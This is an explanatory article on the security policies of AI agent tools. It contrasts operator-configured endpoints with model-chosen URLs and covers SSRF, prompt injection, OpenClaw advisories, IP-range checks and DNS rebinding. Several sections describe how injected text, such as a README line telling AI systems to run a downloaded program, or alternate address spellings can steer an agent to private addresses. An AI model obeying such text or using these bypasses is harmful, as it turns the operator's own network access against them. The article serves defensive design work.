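# Operator-configured endpoints and model-chosen URLs in the security policies of AI agent tools

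## Who supplies the addresses an agent's tools connect to

An AI agent is a program that gives a language model tools, which are pieces of code that search the web, download a page, read a file or run a command. Many of these tools open network connections, and each connection needs an address. The operator, the person or organisation that installs, configures and answers for the agent, sets some of these addresses, such as those of the search server and the model provider. These are called configured endpoints, and the agent uses them from then on. The model chooses other addresses while the agent is working, when it picks a URL and asks a tool to download it.

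Many agent programs apply different rules to operator-configured endpoints and model-chosen URLs. They allow a configured endpoint to be on the operator's own machine or inside a private network, but refuse the same destination when the model chooses it. Whether this makes sense depends on how a model's choice turns into a network request, what the requesting machine can reach, and who else can influence the choice.

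### The agent loop

A language model produces text and cannot open a connection itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, part of its Claude developer documentation, describes the usual arrangement. An application sends the model the user's message and a list of tools with the arguments each accepts. The model returns a structured request with a tool's name and values for its arguments. The application reads those values, runs the operation, such as a database query or web request, and sends the output back with the conversation so far. This loop repeats until the model stops requesting tools.

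When an agent downloads a page, the model writes a string into an argument such as `url`, and ordinary code connects to whatever address the string gives. The connection starts from the machine that runs the code. Anthropic runs a few tools on its own servers, including a web search and a page fetcher, so their requests start inside Anthropic's network. Requests from a tool that the operator runs start inside the operator's network, where an intruder would have much more to gain.

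In *Containing the Autonomous Operator*, a security framework for agents that manage server clusters, Podala Narasimha (2026) points out that tool results re-enter the model's context, the text it works from. Data that one tool returns can therefore influence which tool the model calls next, and with what arguments.

### One host with three connections

Take a single host, the machine on which an agent runs, and give it three network connections.

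SearXNG is an open-source search server that passes a query to Google, Bing, DuckDuckGo and other engines and merges their results. OpenClaw, an agent program that people run on their own machines, can send searches to a private SearXNG server. In the set-up described in OpenClaw's *SearXNG search* documentation, the operator starts SearXNG locally and sets its address to `http://localhost:8888`, either in the configuration file or in the environment variable `SEARXNG_BASE_URL`. Here `localhost` means the same machine, and 8888 is the port number that identifies the program on it. Nous Research's *Web Search & Extract* gives the same address for the company's Hermes agent. When the model calls OpenClaw's search tool, it can change the number of results, the categories and the language, but the documented arguments don't include the server's address.

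A page-fetching tool makes the second connection. In OpenClaw's *Web fetch*, this tool is on by default, and its one required argument is a `url`, which the model supplies. The tool sends an ordinary web request to that address and returns the readable text.

The third goes to the model provider, a company that runs the language model on its own servers and charges for use. Each request goes over the public internet and includes an API key, a secret string that identifies the customer to bill. In a threat analysis of OpenClaw, the Cloud Security Alliance rates exposure of this key as critical. Whoever controls the address the agent uses for its model provider receives the key, so that address needs protecting even though it is public.

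### Who can put an address into the system

Five parties can supply an address to this host.

| Party | Example |
|---|---|
| Operator | Sets the search server's address to `http://localhost:8888` in the agent's configuration |
| User | Pastes a link into the chat and asks for a summary |
| Project author | Writes a download address into the README of a software project that the agent later opens |
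| Model | Writes the address of a documentation page from memory, or guesses it |
| Remote content | A fetched web page contains a link, and the model follows it |

One person can hold several of these roles. On a home computer the operator and the user are usually the same person, while in a company an administrator may configure an agent that hundreds of colleagues use. OpenClaw's *Security trust model* treats anyone who can modify the program's configuration as a trusted operator. That rule is reasonable for people, but it makes write access to the configuration file valuable.

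The last four rows are hard to tell apart in practice. When a link comes from a web page, the model usually reads the page and copies the link into the fetching tool's `url` argument. The tool receives only a string, which does not show whether the user pasted it, the model remembered it or a stranger planted it. The broad term model-influenced input therefore covers any value that the model wrote or chose, or that text read by the model could have shaped. Redirects are a partial exception, because a web server answers a request by naming a different address and the tool can follow it without the model. OpenClaw checks redirects again for this reason.

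Some products try to distinguish addresses by who supplied them. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI security, discussed a rule in Anthropic's page fetcher that stops it from fetching URLs the model made up. He valued the rule because private data can be leaked by writing it into a URL that points to a stranger's server. But he noted that the rule accepts addresses that appear in the results of some other tools, and those results may contain text written by a stranger.

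### Private addresses and server-side request forgery

The destinations a request can reach depend on where it starts. A firewall typically blocks connections from the internet to the machines behind it but lets those machines connect to one another. A program on the example host is already behind the firewall and can reach three kinds of destination that an outsider can't.

Loopback addresses, such as `localhost`, lead to the host itself. Office-network addresses, often beginning with 10 or 192.168, lead to printers, file servers, internal wikis and databases. If the host is a machine rented from a cloud company, 169.254.169.254 leads to the metadata service, which gives the machine information about itself. According to *[BEE-2015] Server-Side Request Forgery (SSRF)*, an engineering reference page, Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds all use this address, and nothing outside the host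 can reach it. The page lists the theft of cloud credentials through the service as one of an attacker's main goals. Below, "private address" means any of these three kinds. According to Docker's documentation for an agent's fetching tool, the tool refuses them all by default, and an operator has to switch on an option to allow them.

Server-side request forgery, or SSRF, means making a program use its own network access to send a request to a place its controller did not intend. *Server Side Request Forgery (SSRF)*, a page in MDN's reference for web developers, gives the example of a website that downloads an image from any URL a visitor provides. The website's server can also reach the company's intranet, so a visitor who enters an intranet address can get the server to fetch an internal page for them. The firewall doesn't block the request because both machines are inside the network.

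The damage an SSRF attack can do depends on which services are listening. OWASP's *Top Ten Proactive Controls 2024* (2024), a guide from a non-profit that publishes software security advice, warns that many servers run local services without any login. Their developers assumed that only programs on the same machine could connect. SSRF breaks that assumption by letting an outsider send requests through the server itself.

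The same risk arises when a model, rather than a visitor, supplies the URL. *SoK* (Dehghantanha, 2026), a survey of attacks on agents, lists SSRF among the old software bugs that come back when tools validate their arguments poorly. On the example host, a fetching tool without checks would connect to `http://localhost:8888` as readily as to a newspaper's website. The search server is of little value to an attacker, but the same machine may also run a database or an administration panel on another port. The tool would return their pages into the model's context, and a later tool call could send them anywhere.

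### The confused deputy

SSRF is one case of the confused deputy problem, an older and more general mistake named by Hardy (1988) in *The Confused Deputy*. Hardy tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates other programs into runnable form, had permission to write files in its own directory, SYSX, so that it could record statistics on how customers used the programming language. The company's billing records were also in SYSX. Customers running the compiler could name a file to receive debugging output, and one customer named the billing file. The operating system let the compiler write to that file because the compiler had permission to write in SYSX, and the billing records were lost.

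Hardy considered the obvious fixes and found none that worked. The compiler could reject names inside SYSX, but the directory did not have that name when the programmers wrote the code, and some customers might have a legitimate reason to write there. It could reject the billing file by name, but someone would have to change the compiler whenever a new sensitive file appeared. Hardy concluded that the compiler held authority from both the company and the customer and had no way to state which it was using for a given file. A confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its own authority on behalf of a person who lacks it.

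Tymshare first added a system call that let the compiler choose which of its two authorities to use before opening a file, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and carry permission to use it. The compiler would hold a capability for the statistics file, and the customer would supply another for the debugging output, so no program would have to look up a file by name and then determine whose permission applied.

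A page-fetching tool is in the same position as the compiler, because the operator gives it network access and the model gives it the address to fetch. The string `http://localhost:8888` is only a name, like the billing file's, with no record of who supplied it. The search tool is closer to a capability, because the operator set its address beforehand and the model can use the server without naming it.

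### Prompt injection

This matters more because the model can pick addresses that serve someone other than its user. Prompt injection is text in a web page, file or message that the model follows as if it were an instruction from its user. In an example from Dehghantanha, a user asks a coding assistant to find a popular software project and set it up. The project's README has a line telling AI systems to download and run a program from a certain site. The assistant may do so, even though the user never saw the line and the person who wrote it never had access to the assistant.

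This resembles SQL injection, a database attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command. Programmers fixed that by sending the database its commands and data separately. David C argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, that no such fix exists for current language models. A model predicts the next token (a word or fragment of a word) from all the text so far, with no internal separation between instructions and data. He calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy". If he is right, an agent contains two deputies, because the model can be confused by what it reads and the fetching tool can then be confused by what the model writes. Programmers can fix only the fetching tool, which is ordinary software.

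*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 injection attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios. An attempt succeeded if the model carried out a harmful action and its final answer showed no sign of it. There were 8,648 successes. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

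Dziemian and colleagues treat these results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not as a rate to expect in the wild, because contestants could read the whole conversation before writing their text and knew which action they had to cause. The models are also from 2025, and the competition has continued since, with rounds through August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of a newer model. Still, 0.5% is one attempt in 200, and successes kept accumulating at a roughly steady pace for as long as people tried. A rate that low is very welcome, but a database needs protection from strangers beyond the model's own resistance to attacks.

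Letting only the owner message an agent does not help much either. As OpenClaw's *Prompt injection* warns, the agent still reads search results, emails and documents that other people wrote.

### Why the model's arguments count as untrusted

A trust boundary is a point where data must be checked as it passes from a party with less authority to a component with more. Dehghantanha puts one where outside content enters the model's context and another where the model's output reaches code that acts on it. If David C is right that nobody can reliably enforce the first boundary, most of the protection has to come from checks at the second, which the `url` argument crosses on every fetch.

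Dehghantanha counts the model's weights, the numbers that training produced, among the components the system has to trust, but calls the model an "untrusted code generator". These positions are consistent because the weights may be exactly what the developer shipped, while the output also depends on everything the model has just read. Podala Narasimha assumes that an attacker has full control of tool choices and arguments once an injection succeeds, and requires every safeguard to hold anyway.

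The argument also holds without an attacker. In *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026) assume that an agent may propose any call it can express, whether through attack, model error or ordinary pursuit of its task, and they want guarantees that hold without knowing which. Suppose searches on the example host start to fail. A helpful model might try to fetch `http://localhost:8888` to find out why, and a model under prompt injection might send the identical request. The fetching tool receives the same string in both cases, so it cannot use the model's intent to tell them apart.

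Designers could instead write the rules into the model's instructions. Millstone and colleagues compared agents that had only such instructions with agents whose tool calls also passed through an enforcing program outside the model. Across 3,621 trials against imitation business systems, enforcement cut the rate of forbidden disclosures and actions in their main comparison from 57.6% to 0.2%. It also cut the share of tasks fulfilled from 79.1% to 60.9%. The trials concerned business records rather than network addresses, some tasks were deliberate attacks, and the researchers' company builds this kind of enforcement. Even so, the drop in forbidden disclosures and actions is large enough to explain why designers put the decision in code.

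OpenClaw tells operators to assume that the model can be manipulated, and it counts a prompt injection as a software flaw only if the injection also bypasses a policy, login or sandbox. The project treats failures of boundary controls as serious. For example, *OpenClaw's gateway config mutation guard allowed unsafe model-driven config writes* (GitHub Advisory Database, 2026) kept a high severity rating even though only the owner's agent could reach the faulty tool, on the grounds that the model is not a trusted party.

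David C relays a rule of thumb from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista: when a model processes information from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. Under this rule, a URL that the model picks after reading a stranger's web page should not reach port 8888 on the operator's machine, because the stranger cannot connect to that port.

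## Why configured services and model-chosen URLs get different rules

In that example, the operator can see what the search server returns by opening a browser on the host and typing in the address, but the stranger cannot connect to port 8888. Because of this difference in access, many agent programs accept an address from the operator but refuse the same address from the model.

### Borrowed access

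An SSRF check stops people from using a tool to reach network addresses they couldn't reach themselves. For example, it stops a stranger on the internet from getting the page-fetching tool to send a request to a private address. If the person who supplied the address could have made the same connection without the tool, the tool gives them no new access for the check to block.

An operator who installed the search server, or at least has an account on the machine, can already connect to it. Writing `http://localhost:8888` into the agent's configuration gives them no new access, so refusing the address would protect the server only from the person who runs it.

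The model is a harder case because it has no network access of its own to compare with the tool's, and the tool can't determine whose request a `url` argument reflects. Under the rule of thumb David C relays, a model-written URL should get only the access of the least privileged person who might have influenced it. If the agent reads the open web, that person could be anyone on the internet, with access only to public addresses.

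This can be written as a function of two inputs, the supplier of the address, *s*, and the destination, *d*. Let R(*s*) be the set of destinations that *s* could reach without the agent's help. Then:

allow(*s*, *d*) = yes if *d* is in R(*s*), and no otherwise.

For the operator of the example host, R contains the public internet and every private address the host can reach. For the model, R contains only the public internet, because it is limited to destinations that everyone whose text the model may have read could reach.

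A list of forbidden addresses can't express this policy because it doesn't record *s*, the party that supplied the address. The policy depends on who supplied the address rather than who triggered the request. In a search, the model decides when to search and what to search for, but the operator chose where the request goes.

The argument depends on the operator having their own access to the private network. Suppose a company rents out agents that run on its own servers, and each customer can fill in a "search server" field on a settings page. The customer configures the agent, but the private network belongs to the hosting company. A customer who enters an address in that network is using the company's access, just as a stranger would be, so the company should check the field as strictly as a URL from the model.

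The function also doesn't cover every harm, because it only determines who may use the agent to reach a private address. A public address can still be the wrong place to send an API key, and a model can leak private data by writing it into a public URL, which was Willison's concern about page fetchers.

### The policy on the example host

An agent program that follows this policy needs two code paths. The strict path applies every network check to URLs from the model. The exempt path allows a configured endpoint to have a private address. The table shows how the policy applies to seven requests from the example host.

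| Who supplied the address | Address | Tool | Decision | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, in the configuration | `http://localhost:8888` | Search | Allow | The operator can already open it |
| Model | `http://localhost:8888` | Page fetching | Refuse | A stranger's text may have shaped the choice |
| Operator, in the configuration | The model provider's public address | Connection to the model | Allow | Anyone can reach it, though the setting needs protection because the API key goes there |
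| Model, copying a link from a search result | A newspaper's website | Page fetching | Allow after checks | Anyone can reach it |
| User, pasting a link into the chat | `http://192.168.1.20/wiki` | Page fetching | Refuse, unless the operator has listed that host | The tool receives only a string from the model |
| Remote web server, through a redirect | `http://169.254.169.254` | Page fetching | Refuse | The server's owner can't reach this host's metadata service |
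| Project author, in a settings file | `http://10.0.0.5` | Search | Refuse | A stranger wrote it, although it looks like configuration |

Under this policy, the agent refuses to summarise a page from the wiki even if the user reads that wiki every day. In OpenClaw, the operator can allow the request by adding the wiki's exact hostname to a list of exceptions, which leaves other private addresses blocked. The exception applies no matter what prompted the model's request, so text planted in a web page could then send the model to the wiki too. The operator has to decide whether that risk is acceptable for this wiki.

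OpenClaw also has a much broader switch, `dangerouslyAllowPrivateNetwork`, which lets the fetching tool reach private addresses in general. According to OpenClaw's documentation, operators should use it only where they trust the URLs the model selects, which is rarely the case for agents that read the open web.

The policy also covers OpenClaw's browser tool, which lets a model operate a real web browser. The tool blocks private destinations unless the operator opts in, according to the project's *Browser control risks*. Anthropic makes a similar division between web tools in Claude Desktop when a company runs it with an outside model provider. The company can choose the search service in its configuration, while page fetching depends on an egress allowlist, a list of outside destinations that the company permits.

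OpenClaw's security fixes also follow this division. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw's web tools strict URL guard could lose DNS pinning* (2026) describes a flaw in how the web tools connected after checking an address. The fix restored full protection for what the advisory calls "strict/untrusted" URL paths. It kept a looser connection method for "trusted/operator-controlled endpoints", but code must now request that method explicitly.

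Two flaws in OpenClaw's browser tool, both published in April 2026, show that the severity of a missing check depends partly on who supplies the address. The tool sends commands to the browser through a control address, which can be on another machine. OpenClaw used to save control addresses without checking them against the operator's network policy. GitHub Advisory Database's *OpenClaw* (2026) scores this flaw at 2.3 out of 10. OpenClaw lets a trusted operator use a private control address by default, so the flaw affected only operators who had explicitly forbidden such addresses. The other flaw, which scores 6.9 in a separate GitHub Advisory Database entry, was that OpenClaw's default could let the browser open pages on the private network when operators expected it to block them.

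### Five assumptions

The exemption for configured endpoints is sound only if five conditions hold. Flaws in released software have violated each one, and later sections refer to them by number.

1. Only the operator can write the setting. The exempt path accepts a private address because the operator supplied it. If a stranger's project file can set the search server's address, or if the model can edit the configuration, the search tool will connect to private addresses for someone who couldn't reach them alone. The program usually can't detect this afterwards, because a configuration file looks the same whoever wrote it. OpenClaw's *Threat model (MITRE ATLAS)*, a draft catalogue of attacks on the program, still has a check on the configuration's integrity among its recommendations for future work.

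2. Nothing model-influenced can replace the setting for a single call. A programmer might give the search tool an optional argument for a different server address, perhaps to make testing easier. The configuration file would stay intact, but the model could supply an address of its own and have it take the exempt path. OpenClaw's SearXNG tool has no such argument.

3. The exemption covers that service alone. The operator approved one server, and a programmer can easily turn that approval into permission for a whole tool to use the private network. OpenClaw's search tool had a flaw of this kind. According to Rapid7, a security company, the tool followed redirects from the sources cited in search results under a policy that allowed private addresses. Anyone who could influence those redirects could therefore send requests into the operator's network. A narrower exemption belongs to one origin,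 the combination of protocol, hostname and port. OpenClaw's *Network proxy* describes checks on the configured origin for model providers that run locally.

4. The service does not fetch for the model what the strict path would refuse. A search server receives words, so the model has little control over where the server connects. A page-reading service receives a URL and connects to it. OpenClaw's fetching tool can pass a page that it fails to read to Firecrawl, a service that downloads pages in its own way. If an operator runs a service like this inside the private network, the agent's connection to it is legitimate, but the service may then open an internal address that the agent's own tool would have refused.

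5. The agent treats what the service returns as untrusted. The operator chose the search server but did not write the web pages whose titles and extracts it returns. OpenClaw puts text from outside sources between randomly generated markers, so that a page's author can't predict the closing marker and imitate it, and adds a security notice for the model. For the reason David C gives, these markers help but can't guarantee anything. The agent also has to send any URL that the model picks from the search results down the strict path.

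The strict rules for model-chosen URLs protect private services only if the operator also disables, isolates or supervises command execution. A model that can run commands can request `http://localhost:8888` with any ordinary download program, bypassing the page-fetching tool's checks. By default, OpenClaw lets an agent run commands on the host without asking for approval, and it describes this as an intentional choice for a single trusted operator. For operators who need a strong boundary, OpenClaw recommends sandboxing, which means running commands in a restricted environment.

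### OpenClaw's trusted operator

OpenClaw's central program, the gateway, receives messages, routes them to agents and enforces the rules on tools. OpenClaw's stated trust model supports one trust boundary per gateway, meaning a single operator or a team whose members trust one another.

The rule that anyone who can edit the configuration counts as a trusted operator restates assumption 1 as a definition. It is reasonable on a home computer because a person who can edit files in the operator's account can usually do far worse things than change the address of a search server. The rule settles who is responsible for the configuration file, but the operator still has to keep the model and other people from writing to it.

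#### Shared deployments

The exemption for configured endpoints rests on the claim that they grant nothing new, but that claim covers only the operator's access, not the access of everyone else who can use the tool. Suppose a company's configured search server indexes internal personnel documents instead of the web. A contractor who can message the agent but has no login for that server could ask the agent to search it. The contractor would then be using the agent's access to the documents, even though the operator supplied the address and every network check worked correctly.

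OpenClaw does not claim to prevent this. Everyone who can message an agent with tools shares that agent's authority to use them. By default, an unsandboxed agent can also read and search the sessions of every other agent on the same gateway, including other users' transcripts. A search made for one colleague could therefore appear in another colleague's conversation. Operators can narrow this access and assign roles that limit what each teammate's connection may do. OpenClaw calls these roles collaboration guardrails and warns that they do not isolate users from one another.

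An earlier edition of OpenClaw's security guidance assumed a personal assistant with one user. It warned that if everyone in a company's Slack workspace can message the agent, any of them can cause it to use its browser, network and file tools, and may be able to extract any secrets it holds. It accepted an agent shared by a single team whose members trust one another, provided that the agent handled only business matters and ran on a dedicated machine with its own accounts. The current guidance describes group chats and multi-user operation as supported, but still only among people who trust each other.

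People who don't trust each other need separate gateways with separate credentials, and ideally separate machines. A company that hosts agents should run an isolated gateway for each customer. This separation also restores the argument for the exemption, as long as each gateway can reach only the private services its users are allowed to use.

#### Which bug reports count

The trust model also determines what OpenClaw treats as a vulnerability. Its maintainers normally close reports of prompt injection alone and reports that assume hostile users on a shared gateway. An earlier version of OpenClaw's *Security Policy* also excludes reports in which the attacker first needs write access to the gateway's files or the agent's memory files. By that standard, an operator's ability to point the search tool at an internal database is not a flaw, because only someone who already counts as an operator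 could do it.

A report counts only if it shows that an attacker got past a documented boundary. The configuration-writing flaw met this standard because the faulty guard was the documented boundary between the model and the operator.

Some reports about operators also count as vulnerabilities. In OpenClaw, only connections with the `operator.admin` permission are supposed to change certain lists of approved senders, but the GitLab Advisory Database describes a command that let a connection with the lesser `operator.write` permission change them. According to the advisory, this is not a generic "trusted operator can do things" claim, because OpenClaw's own rules already distinguished the two permissions. The flaw in saved browser addresses is similar. A private control address is acceptable by default, but an operator who had forbidden such addresses was entitled to have OpenClaw enforce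 the ban.

This approach spares maintainers from treating intended features as emergencies, but it relies on operators to know that a shared gateway gives all its users the same tools and that anyone who can edit its configuration effectively controls the agent. Someone who installs OpenClaw for a group without reading the trust model could easily assume that it isolates users from one another.

### Checking the operator's addresses too

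Some designers also check configured addresses. Cisco AI Defense's *SSRF protection* describes how DefenseClaw, a Cisco security tool that includes a proxy for language-model traffic, validates webhooks even though the operator configures them. A webhook is an address that receives a message when some event occurs, and DefenseClaw can use one to send notices. It accepts only web addresses that include a hostname, looks the name up when it can, and rejects the setting if the name resolves to a private address. It also rejects `localhost` by default.

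An operator who needs a local webhook for development can allow it by setting the environment variable `DEFENSECLAW_WEBHOOK_ALLOW_LOCALHOST`. This exception covers only loopback, so a webhook on another machine in the office network still fails. Glama's *Threat Model* describes a comparable check in a third-party bridge between Claude and OpenClaw. The bridge validates the OpenClaw gateway's configured address at startup and blocks requests to private ranges.

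The best reason for such a check is that operators make mistakes. They mistype addresses, copy settings from tutorials and reuse files written for a different network. They may also paste in an address from someone else without working out where it leads. In that case the operator wrote the setting, as assumption 1 requires, but someone else chose its value. A check on the destination can catch this, unlike a rule based only on who saved the setting.

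The check also limits the damage when assumption 1 fails outright. An attacker who changes the webhook address can't simply point it at the metadata service. They could still point it at a public server and collect the notices, so the configuration file needs protection in either design.

DefenseClaw's check is better at catching mistakes than at stopping a determined attacker. It looks up the hostname when it reads the configuration, but the hostname's owner can later point it to a different address. Cisco AI Defense notes that DefenseClaw has no firewall-wide DNS pinning, which means connecting to the same address that was checked. The separate check in its proxy detects private addresses written as numbers, but lets hostnames through without looking them up.

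This kind of validation causes problems for people who run their own services. The operator of the example host deliberately put the search server on the same machine, partly to avoid depending on an outside search company. If the agent rejected the server's address, search would not work until the operator found a way around the check. The operator could move the server to a public address, which would expose it to the internet unnecessarily, or patch the agent's code and repeat the patch after every update. The easiest option would be to turn on whatever setting stops the error.

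If a single setting governs both configured endpoints and model-chosen URLs, an operator who turns on private-network access just to reach one search server also opens the database and the administration panel to the page-fetching tool. This weakens protection against prompt injection, which is the more serious threat. Even an exception for `localhost` may be too wide, because an entry that names only a host presumably admits every port on it.

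The right default depends on where a service normally runs. Webhooks commonly go to chat or alerting services on the public internet, so a private address is a fair sign of a mistake, and asking for confirmation is little trouble for most operators. Self-hosted search servers and local models normally have private addresses, so a check that rejects them will mostly interrupt people who have made no mistake.

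An agent can also combine the two approaches. When an operator enters a private address, the agent can show where it leads, ask for confirmation and record the exception for that one service. It can also refuse the cloud metadata address for every search server, since nobody runs one there. This would catch most mistakes, and the operator would never need to loosen the rules for model-chosen URLs.

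## How a model-chosen URL is checked before the connection

The strict path takes a URL from the model and must either refuse it or connect to a machine that anyone on the internet could reach. A connection goes to an IP address, the number that identifies a machine on a network, but most URLs contain a name such as `example.com` instead. The owner of a name decides which address it leads to, so a stranger can point an innocent-looking name at 127.0.0.1, the usual address for `localhost`. The strict path therefore has to find the address, check whether it is public, and make sure the connection goes to that address.

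### The checks in order

In pseudocode, the strict path looks like this:

```
fetch_untrusted(url):
    repeat up to 4 times:              # first request, then 3 redirects
        target = parse(url)            # refuse if this fails
        refuse unless target.scheme is "http" or "https"
        addresses = resolve(target.host)    # refuse if this fails
        refuse if any of the addresses is not public
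        response = connect(addresses[0], target)    # no second lookup
        if response is not a redirect: return response
        url = the address named in the redirect
    refuse                             # too many redirects
```

Parsing splits the URL into its scheme (the part before the colon), host, port and path. The check and the connection should both use the same parsed result. If each parses the original string with its own code, they may get different hosts.

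The scheme check comes next because some schemes don't lead to the web. For example, a `file:` URL makes many programs read a file from the local disk. OpenClaw's page-fetching tool accepts only `http` and `https`. The limit of three redirects in the pseudocode is that tool's default.

To resolve the host, the program asks the domain name system (DNS) for the addresses behind its name. One name can have several addresses, and the program may try any of them, so it should refuse the request if even one is private. A failed lookup should also end the request. According to source comments in Docs.rs' *zagens-cli 0.8.3*, the published code of a small agent program, if the guard lets a URL through after a failed lookup, the networking library will do its own lookup, and the result will go unchecked.

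### Which addresses to refuse

An IPv4 address has 32 bits, usually written as four decimal numbers. The newer IPv6 addresses have 128 bits, written as groups of hexadecimal digits, with `::` standing for a run of zeros. An address followed by a slash and a number describes a range. For example, 10.0.0.0/8 means every address whose first 8 bits match those of 10.0.0.0.

OpenClaw publishes a list of IP address ranges for operators to block in their own proxies and firewalls. Most of the list appears below, and it works equally well for a strict URL-checking path.

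| Ranges | Use |
|---|---|
| 127.0.0.0/8, ::1 | Loopback, the host itself |
| 10.0.0.0/8, 172.16.0.0/12, 192.168.0.0/16, fc00::/7 | Private networks |
| 169.254.0.0/16, fe80::/10 | Link-local, including the cloud metadata service |
| 100.64.0.0/10 | Addresses that internet providers share among customers |
| 0.0.0.0/8, :: | "This network" or no particular address |
| 198.18.0.0/15, 2001:2::/48 | Testing the speed of network equipment |
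| 2001:db8::/32, 203.0.113.0/24, 198.51.100.0/24, 192.0.2.0/24 | Examples in documentation |
| 224.0.0.0/4, ff00::/8 | Multicast, which sends to many machines at once |
| 240.0.0.0/4 | Reserved |
| ::ffff:0:0/96, 64:ff9b::/96, 2002::/16, 2001::/32 | IPv6 addresses that contain an IPv4 address |

The last row causes the most trouble. There are several ways to embed an IPv4 address in an IPv6 one, designed so that the two kinds of network could work together. In the IPv4-mapped form, the last 32 bits are the IPv4 address. Since 127.0.0.1 is 7f000001 in hexadecimal, `::ffff:127.0.0.1` and `::ffff:7f00:1` are the same address, and both spellings can lead to loopback. A check that covers only the IPv4 ranges won't match this address and will let it through.

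A check for mapped addresses can still miss one if it examines the address as text. This happened in auth-fetch-mcp, a tool that lets AI assistants read web pages that require a login. According to *CVE-2026-49857*, an entry in OSV, a public database of flaws in open-source software, version 3.0.1 tested whether a mapped address ended in an IPv4 address written as four decimal numbers. But the standard URL parser had already rewritten the address in hexadecimal, so the test missed it and the tool could reach services on the operator's machine that it was supposed to block. Comparing the address's 128 bits avoids the problem, because they are the same however the address is written.

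When a program finds an IPv4 address embedded in an IPv6 address, it can refuse the whole IPv6 range or extract the IPv4 address and classify that. Refusing is simpler, but on networks that use NAT64, which lets IPv6-only machines reach IPv4-only websites through 64:ff9b::/96, the tool would refuse a large part of the ordinary web. OpenClaw's classifier extracts the embedded address and checks it.

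### Gaps in OpenClaw's range check

OpenClaw's list of blocked addresses used to be shorter. OSV's *GHSA-4rqq-w8v4-7p47* (2026) describes `isPrivateIpv4()`, the function the guard used to identify blocked IPv4 addresses. It covered a narrow set of private ranges but omitted several others that standards documents reserve for special uses. The page-fetching tool would therefore accept an address in 198.18.0.0/15, the range for testing network equipment. The flaw affected versions up to 2026.2.21-2, and the fix was planned for 2026.2.22.

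OpenClaw's maintainers called the severity low, although the advisory carries a medium score of 6.9 out of 10. Their reasoning seems right for most hosts, because an attacker gains nothing from an address where no machine answers, and few home or office networks have anything in the testing range. The exceptions are networks whose administrators used a special range for internal machines because it was unlikely to clash with other addresses.

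In follow-up work, the maintainers moved OpenClaw's separate range checks, including those in the gateway and the browser tool, onto one shared classifier. When each part of the system keeps its own list, someone can fix one list and leave the same hole in the others.

Researchers went on finding gaps all the same. Between 17 February and 31 March 2026, five advisories, counting this one, described addresses that the guard failed to recognise:

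- Mapped addresses written out in full, without the `::` abbreviation, got past the guard until version 2026.2.14, according to OSV's *GHSA-jrvc-8ff5-2f9f* (2026).
- OSV's *GHSA-8cp7-rp8r-mg77* (2026) concerns ISATAP, another scheme for embedding IPv4 addresses. OpenClaw added it in 2026.2.19, with tests for both private and public embedded addresses.
- IPv6 multicast was missing until 2026.2.25. In OSV's *GHSA-h97f-6pqj-q452* (2026) the maintainers treat this as extra hardening, because the tools send only web requests and those don't work over multicast.
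- Four more special IPv6 ranges counted as public until 2026.3.28, as GitLab's *GHSA-g86v-f9qv-rh6m* (2026) records.

*OpenClaw < 2026.3.28*, an entry by the security company VulnCheck, classifies the last of these under the standard heading "Incomplete List of Disallowed Inputs". The heading fits all five, because a list of forbidden ranges allows any range missing from it.

A programmer can instead accept only addresses known to be public, which makes a forgotten range much less likely to matter. For IPv6, that means starting from 2000::/3, the block from which all ordinary public addresses currently come. The guard would then have refused multicast and the mapped forms without a specific rule for either. It would still need exceptions for the special ranges in the table that are inside that block, such as 2002::/16. It would also need a check for ISATAP addresses, which have their marker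 and the embedded IPv4 address in the second half and can have an ordinary public prefix in the first.

A longer blocklist can also break page fetching for legitimate users. Some proxy programs, such as Clash and Surge, answer every name lookup with a placeholder address from 198.18.0.0/15 and later translate it back into the real destination. When OpenClaw blocked that range, page fetching stopped working for people who used these programs. OpenClaw's code change *feat(web-fetch): add ssrfPolicy.allowRfc2544BenchmarkRange config option* closed six reports of the problem by letting the operator unblock that range alone. It also caches pages fetched under the looser setting separately, so the tool won't later return them under the strict setting.

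Behind such a proxy, every name resolves to a placeholder, so OpenClaw's classifier can no longer distinguish a newspaper's website from an internal wiki. OpenClaw therefore advises leaving this option off unless the proxy applies its own rules about destinations.

### DNS rebinding and pinning

Even with a perfect classifier, the strict path can connect to a private address if it looks up the hostname twice, because its owner can change the answer between lookups. This is called DNS rebinding.

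| Step | What the program does | Answer from the name's owner | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Check | Looks up the host and classifies the address | A public address | The URL passes |
| 2. Connection, moments later | Looks up the same host again | 127.0.0.1 | The program connects to itself |

Every DNS answer includes a time to live, which limits how long other machines may reuse it. The domain's owner sets this limit very low so that the second lookup fetches a new answer. Both answers are valid, and a log that records only the hostname will show nothing odd.

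The second lookup is easy to overlook because it usually happens inside a library. WeKnora, a system for searching documents with a language model, had this flaw in its page-fetching tool before version 0.3.0. Miggo's *CVE-2026-30858* describes how WeKnora checked the URL once and then passed it unchanged to a headless browser (one that runs without a window), which looked up the name again. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-30858 Detail*, the entry in the US government's vulnerability database, an attacker needed no login to exploit the flaw.

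With DNS pinning, the program resolves the name once, classifies the resulting address and connects to it without a second lookup, so the name's owner can't redirect the connection by changing the DNS record after the check. The program still sends the original hostname, because the server may host many websites at one address, and for an `https` URL it still checks that the server's certificate matches the hostname.

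Programmers can get the same protection by moving the check into the lookup that the connection uses. Docs.rs' *agnt-tools 0.3.1* describes this change in a library of tools for agents. Version 0.2 validated the addresses and then passed the raw URL to a networking library, which resolved it again. After finding this gap in a review of their own code, the developers replaced the networking library's resolver with a guarded one. This is arguably the safer design, because any request a programmer later adds through the same client is checked automatically.

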